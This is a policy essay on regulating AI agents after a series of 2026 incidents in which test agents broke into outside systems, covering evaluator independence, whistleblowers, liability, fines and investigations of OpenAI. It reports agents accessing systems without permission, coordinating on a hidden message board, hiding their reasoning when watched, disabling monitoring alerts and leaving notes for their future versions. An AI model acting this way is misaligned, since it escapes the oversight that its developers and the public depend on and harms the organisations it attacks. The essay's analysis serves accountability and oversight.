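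Judging by the published terms, his criticism seems right. An evaluator who can see code and training data may learn a lot about a model, but poor communication between teams was a large part of what went wrong at OpenAI before the break-in. An outsider would be much more likely to find such a problem in staff conversations than in training data.

### The dispute over independence

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. The two companies had already formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it, according to Anthropic (2025). Faculty, an AI firm that Accenture agreed in January 2026 to buy, is responsible for the evaluation work. eWEEK's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) reports that Faculty already did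 safety work for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Faculty's chief executive was to become Accenture's chief technology officer. In that role, he would help run a company that profits when its clients trust Claude.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent, and the number of signatories later passed 200. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they asked that, at a minimum, AI companies not own or govern the evaluator, not have other significant business with it, and not pay it in a way that depends on its findings. Accenture does not meet the second of these conditions.

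Anthropic has given several reasons for choosing Accenture. It called the work important and urgent, and said that it would pay Accenture directly for now but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. The deal leaves Anthropic free to use other evaluators. These are decent reasons to hire Accenture as a tester, but they don't resolve the objection to calling it independent. In October, Anthropic itself listed freedom from financial and operational dependence among its requirements for evaluators.

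Financial auditing shows why the second condition matters. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for it. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It still let those companies pay for their audits, but it set up a separate board to inspect the auditors, which AI evaluation does not have.

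Critics including David Sacks, the former White House adviser, also doubt that METR is independent, because it has connections to people who invest in Anthropic or work there. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it, and it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That removes the most direct financial pressure, but any evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to be lenient. METR has acknowledged that such concerns influenced its report on OpenAI. A law guaranteeing access would address this problem better than any choice of evaluator.

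#### Who controls the report

Control over publication matters as much as funding. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, although both had publicly promised editorial independence. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that METR had the right to publish without a veto.

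The worry about secrets is reasonable. METR (2026) refers to unreleased models by code names such as "playful-panda" and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's output. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models this year, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But a trade secret can also be evidence. The details of a training run, for example, may explain why a model learned to hack its way out of tests. METR's right to object publicly to a redaction is a good compromise for now. Readers cannot judge the objection without seeing what was redacted, but an independent referee with access to the full report could.

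Readers also need to know what an evaluator did not examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, not whether it follows its developer's intentions. A customer who heard only that METR had evaluated the model might assume the assessment covered both.

### Employees who speak up

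Evaluators depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies that might be at fault, as The Hill reported.

California's SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from punishing employees for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not list outside evaluators among the recipients, and it protects only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

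A dispute at OpenAI shows why that matters. In October the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Either way, employees who have followed the dispute may hesitate to contact an evaluator, especially if the evaluator has to tell OpenAI that they did. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Adding approved evaluators to the list in SB 53 would give those interviews legal protection.

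### Lawsuits and personal penalties

Liability can make a company more careful by charging it for harm that would otherwise fall on outsiders. Suppose proper monitoring of risky tests costs an AI company $200,000 a year and prevents a 5% yearly chance of a $10 million loss to someone else. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so the monitoring is worthwhile for society, but a company that never pays for the damage saves money by skipping it. If victims always discover who harmed them and recover their losses, the company will pay for the monitoring. If only 30% of them do, its expected bill is $150,000, which is less than the monitoring costs. Victims who never learn of a break-in cannot sue, so liability would work much better alongside a duty to notify them.

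Existing law closes some gaps. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't specify which of these companies should pay. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, it makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence when a defect injures a person, damages private property or destroys private data. The directive doesn't cover a business's financial losses, so the wholesaler would still depend on its contracts.

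Those contracts may shift blame towards deployers. A large supplier can offer standard terms that cap its liability and make the customer responsible for checking every output. Given the evidence on automation bias, that checking requirement is unfair for an agent that takes hundreds of actions a day, because the supplier knows that no customer can check them all.

#### Should individuals face punishment?

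Some critics want penalties for people as well as companies. Arthur Goldstuck, who runs the South African research firm World Wide Worx, told ITWeb that only serious consequences such as jail time would work. Executives would have to serve a jail sentence themselves, whereas a company can treat a fine as a business expense.

Punishment can fall on the wrong person. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had neglected her duty, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each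 car from two to one.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system often absorbs the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A clerk who approves 150 requests a day would be in that position. Punishing her would do little to make the next clerk more attentive, and would give the people who designed her job no reason to change it.

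Personal penalties could also discourage candour. A manager who might go to prison over an incident has a reason to avoid putting doubts in writing and to call lawyers before contacting the victim. Fear of lawsuits already deters reporting in healthcare, and fear of prosecution would probably deter it more.

Both problems are smaller if the law punishes dishonesty and neglect instead of the incident itself. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. Under that rule, they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false report, but not for losing money. An AI law could require a senior executive to certify that staff had tested the network, the monitors and the shutdown before a dangerous run. It could reserve personal penalties for executives who lie about the tests, hide an incident or ignore a warning they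 had the power to act on. Neither an executive who promptly reported a failure nor the engineer who started the run would have much to fear.

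## Can these duties be enforced?

Governments can enforce parts of these duties, mainly against large companies that sell AI systems within their borders. Even then, an authority has to get most of its evidence from the company it is investigating, and may never learn of an incident the company does not disclose. No authority appears to have penalised a company under an AI-specific law over the 2026 break-ins. The main legal actions so far rely on older laws against unfair and deceptive business practices.

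### The company holds the logs

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI held most of the records of what its agents had done and what its staff had known. In their letter of 10 August, the 29 members of Congress asked the company to publish the logs and answer 23 questions by 24 August. OpenAI replied on 31 August, according to Rep. Casar's office, though press reports date the reply to 2 September.

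The reply referred the members to a conference presentation, a blog post, the investigation by METR and Redwood, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. It did not include the logs, and Casar's answer of 2 September mentions no reason for withholding them. OpenAI could have had good reasons not to publish the logs, since they probably contain working attacks and details of other companies' systems, but a regulator could still read them in confidence.

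Casar listed several questions that OpenAI had left unanswered, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission, what happened to the credentials and data they took, and whether the company had shared information with law enforcement. He asked for full answers by 15 September.

OpenAI had no legal duty to answer, because a letter from individual members of Congress is only a request. A committee can issue a subpoena, but all the signatories were Democrats, who do not take control of the House committees until January 2027.

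Citing the New York Times, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that OpenAI had given the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, data covering only one week. Casar gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. On either account, the investigators could not examine the agents' first message boards in May or the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the investigators' requests and whether they had seen the full logs of the instructions given to the agents.

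Logs may also become less informative. According to Blumenthal, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of hiding its reasoning when it knew it was being watched. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A regulator therefore cannot take a lack of alerts as proof that nothing happened.

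One inexpensive remedy is to make companies keep their records. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general, Bird (2026), and 14 counterparts from other states told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material and warned that courts could penalise it if it did not. A law could go further and require developers to send an outside custodian a digital fingerprint of each log as they create it. This is a short code, calculated from the log, that would change if the log were altered. The developer could keep the log private, and an investigator could later confirm that nobody had altered it. However, a fingerprint cannot show that the log was complete to begin with.

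### Finding incidents that nobody reported

A regulator cannot punish a company for hiding an incident that nobody outside the company noticed, and there could be many such incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. TechRadar had counted roughly 30 publicly disclosed cases across four companies. The two counts may use different definitions. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) also notes that the 80 are OpenAI's own reports and not confirmed cyberattacks.

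Victims' records are one check, which worked at Hugging Face but not at two of the organisations that Claude models entered. An authority could also compare victims' reports with developers' reports, and ask questions when a victim reports an incident that no developer has reported.

Agents sometimes leave traces in public. According to Blumenthal's letter, researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about the activity by June and took steps to cut off access. If so, the company knew well before outsiders did. Blumenthal asked OpenAI when it found out and why it had not disclosed the activity.

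Employees can reveal problems that leave no public trace. Much of the attorneys general's letter of 3 August relies on Reuters interviews with people familiar with OpenAI's work. They described notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself, and tests in which something had disconnected the monitoring systems. The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers. California's Department of Justice has also invited tips about similar incidents through its website (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). But employees can report only what they know, and Reuters' sources said that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous tests.

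Inspectors can find incidents that employees have missed, but reading records at random would be a poor way to do it. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006. An inspector who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. A far more efficient method would be to use the network records to list every internet connection from a test that should have had none, and read only those runs. This method would miss incidents that stayed inside the company's network, such as an agent disabling its own monitor.

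### Are the penalties large enough?

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, H.R. 9917, would allow a fine of up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or up to $20 million a day for violating its rules on emergency orders. The table compares these maximum fines with the daily revenue of two companies. The smaller one earns $500 million a year from its AI system, just enough for the bill to apply. The larger one earns $70 billion a year, which unconfirmed press reports give as OpenAI's annual run rate.

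| Maximum fine | Smaller company, about $1.4 million a day | Larger company, about $190 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million a day | About 1.5 times its daily revenue | About 1% of its daily revenue |
| $20 million a day | About 15 times its daily revenue | About 10% of its daily revenue |

If both companies filed an incident report 20 days late, each could be fined up to $40 million. That is about 29 days of revenue for the smaller company and five hours for the larger one.

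Actual fines could be much lower. The department would have to consider how serious the violation was, how much the company was to blame, whether it had broken the rules before and whether it had come forward voluntarily. It would also have to hold a hearing if the company wanted one. A minor violation would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. A company might argue that a report filed a few days late falls under this exception.

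The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If a company could be fined up to $200 million for hiding an incident for 100 days, and the department has a 10% chance of finding out, the expected fine is at most $20 million. Hiding the incident is then cheaper than disclosing it if disclosure would cost the company $50 million in lost sales. The chance of discovery would have to exceed 25% for the expected fine to be larger than the lost sales.

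Daily fines can also discourage a late confession. A company that comes forward on day 100 faces a fine of up to $200 million, while one that stays silent may never pay anything. The department could reduce this problem by announcing in advance how much it would cut the fine for a company that comes forward.

For the larger company, even the higher fine might cost less than obeying an emergency order. If an order would stop all its sales, the company would save money by disobeying and paying $20 million a day whenever it earned more than that per day after running costs. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court could then order the company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refused.

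A fine based on a company's revenue would affect large and small companies more evenly. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the larger company, 3% would be $2.1 billion. Fines at H.R. 9917's ordinary maximum would take nearly three years to add up to that amount.

### Systems that the rules miss

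Some agents run where a developer or regulator has little control over them. The table shows what each safeguard could still do in four such cases.

| Case | Incident reporting | Tested shutdown | Accountable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of open-weight models | Hosts, deployers and victims can report | Each operator can test its own shutdown, but nobody can stop every copy | The business that runs a copy can name an overseer |
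| Foreign developers | Local deployers and victims can report | Local hosts can stop the model, and deployers can revoke credentials | A law can require the developer to have a local representative |
| Companies below the thresholds | Customers can require notice by contract | A small deployer can run a simple drill | One manager can take responsibility |
| Internal systems never offered to customers | Employees and victims can report, and a law can cover internal use | The developer can test the shutdown on every copy it controls | The board and outside evaluators can supervise the work |

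#### Open-weight models

H.R. 9917 covers commercial operators whether or not they developed the model, so it could cover a cloud company that earned $500 million a year from hosting someone else's open-weight model. But it might not cover a developer that only published the weights for download, because the bill refers to hosted services and similar arrangements. The department would have to consider how developers release model weights when it updated the bill's definitions each year, and could use those updates to narrow this gap.

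None of the safeguards will work against a criminal who runs a copy of an agent on private machines, because the criminal won't report incidents or obey an order to stop. The victim can still block the agent's access, and a cloud company can shut down any rented machines it uses.

#### Foreign developers

A government has the most influence over foreign developers with customers, staff or assets in its territory. The AI Act covers developers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and requires most non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative there. H.R. 9917 would let the department investigate abroad only as far as applicable law allows, and a foreign government could refuse to help.

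Victims may also be in a different country from the developer. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Australian officials can examine the portal's own logs, but a company in California holds the record of the agent's instructions and reasoning, so they need its cooperation or help from American authorities. An agreement between regulators to share reports and preserve evidence for one another would help, even if their countries had different laws.

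#### Small companies and internal systems

H.R. 9917 would not cover a developer with $400 million in annual revenue, even if its model could hack as well as a larger rival's. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but not of how much harm its agents could do. The department could revise the definitions to include such a company, although it would have to consider the burden on small businesses.

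Internal systems should be the easiest to stop, since the developer controls every copy, but they are among the hardest for outsiders to see. H.R. 9917 leaves a gap for unreleased models. A law that covered a developer's most capable models from the start of training would close that gap, but it would also produce more reports about research that never leads to a product.

### Can regulators judge what they receive?

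A regulator with full access to a company's records may be unable to use them because there are too many to read. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts after its break-ins. At one minute each, reading them all would take one person about 4,000 working years. AI companies face the same difficulty, which is why they rely heavily on AI systems to monitor their tests.

Agencies would also need enough specialists who could tell whether a company's answers made sense. CISA, which would run the reporting and shutdown rules under H.R. 9917, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. It could hire outside evaluators, provided they were independent of the companies they checked.

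Inspectors need more expertise to judge some of the three safeguards than others. A shutdown drill is probably the easiest to judge, because an inspector can choose the task, watch the stop and read the logs of the systems the agent was using. At the wholesaler, someone who knows nothing about language models could check whether the bank had received another payment.

An inspector can quickly find out who is responsible for overseeing an agent, but must interview staff and read past decisions to learn whether that person could have stopped it. Incident reports are the hardest to judge, because the inspector must look for events the company left out and may need to replay the agent's actions to test the company's explanation. A small agency could therefore start by attending drills and investigating a few serious reports in depth, and use standard forms to sort the rest.

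### Investigations under existing law

Federal and state authorities have already acted on the safety of AI agents without waiting for new AI laws. The table shows the latest known status of their main actions.

| Authority | Action | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of 15 states | On 3 August, told OpenAI to preserve records, protect whistleblowers and stop certain hacking tests | No joint lawsuit over the break-in appears to have followed |
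| California | Subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September and sued it on 16 November | Before the San Francisco Superior Court, with no ruling on the claims |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | On 14 October, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Inquiry continuing, with plans to question executives |

Florida's attorney general, one of the 15, has separately asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. At least eight states have also sued the company over a different issue, harm from its chatbot.

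#### California's lawsuit

California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and that its unsafe tests are a public nuisance. Neither claim requires the AI system to be on sale, so the lawsuit can cover the research model that might fall outside H.R. 9917. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

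*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the total would be $400,000, which a company with annual revenue of $70 billion takes in about every three minutes. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement to a customer as a violation. California courts counted misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants this way, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million.

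The lawsuit also shows how a company can limit what it hands over in response to a subpoena. According to the Attorney General of California, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation. It told reporters that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

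The two sides appear to disagree about how OpenAI learned of the break-in. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's August report says the company made the connection itself on 20 July and then informed Hugging Face. Internal messages and alert records should show which account is correct.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. He added that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. But if the case settles before trial, much of the evidence may stay private.

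#### The federal inquiry

*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC's demands are each more than 50 pages long and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing material. The commission can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them, and it has used this power against companies that failed to protect customers' data. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when the agents they instruct in hacking tests cause harm, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

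It is less clear how consumer protection law applies to a break-in at another company. The FTC would have a stronger case if it could show that a developer told customers its testing was secure while knowing it was not, which may be why the agency asked for marketing material. FTC inquiries can take years, so this one may not soon affect how companies run their tests.

Curi also reports that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced that all AI companies must notify those affected and repair the damage immediately when an incident occurs. This could fill the gap in laws that require companies to report incidents only to an authority. But she cites no legal basis for the requirement and no penalty for ignoring it, so it may be no easier to enforce than a voluntary promise.

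### What voluntary commitments have delivered

Voluntary disclosure has so far given the public more detail about the 2026 break-ins than legal demands have. Within six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had published a technical report and let METR and Redwood publish theirs. Anthropic searched its own records without being ordered to and disclosed the break-ins it found. Regulators' investigations are slower, and the documents they collect often stay confidential.

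However, the companies chose what to disclose. OpenAI described one incident at length but did not tell members of Congress how many similar ones there had been. It also did not publish the exact instructions and scoring rules given to the agents, which outsiders would need to check why the agents behaved as they did. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from California's investigation, and the state says OpenAI still has not given details of all of them.

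A company can also interpret its own promises generously. In their August letter, the members of Congress wrote that in February OpenAI had released a model it rated as high risk for hacking, without the safeguards against misbehaviour that its safety framework prescribed. OpenAI justified this by saying that the model could not act independently for long periods. According to Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI had acknowledged that same month that it lacked robust tests for that ability. An outside authority would have been less likely to accept the justification without such tests.

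Governments can make some voluntary promises binding. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI made security commitments in a binding agreement with California when it restructured in 2025. One was to have an internal committee review the safety of each model. Blumenthal has asked when OpenAI's safety committee learned of the break-ins and whether the company rejected any of the committee's recommendations. If the agreement covers that committee's work, California may be able to demand answers.

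Laws against deception can also make a public promise enforceable, because a company that says it monitors every test and knowingly doesn't may be misleading its customers. But this gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that never claimed to test its shutdown would be harder to sue for deception than one that claimed to and didn't. A law that set the same minimum duties for every developer would remove that advantage.
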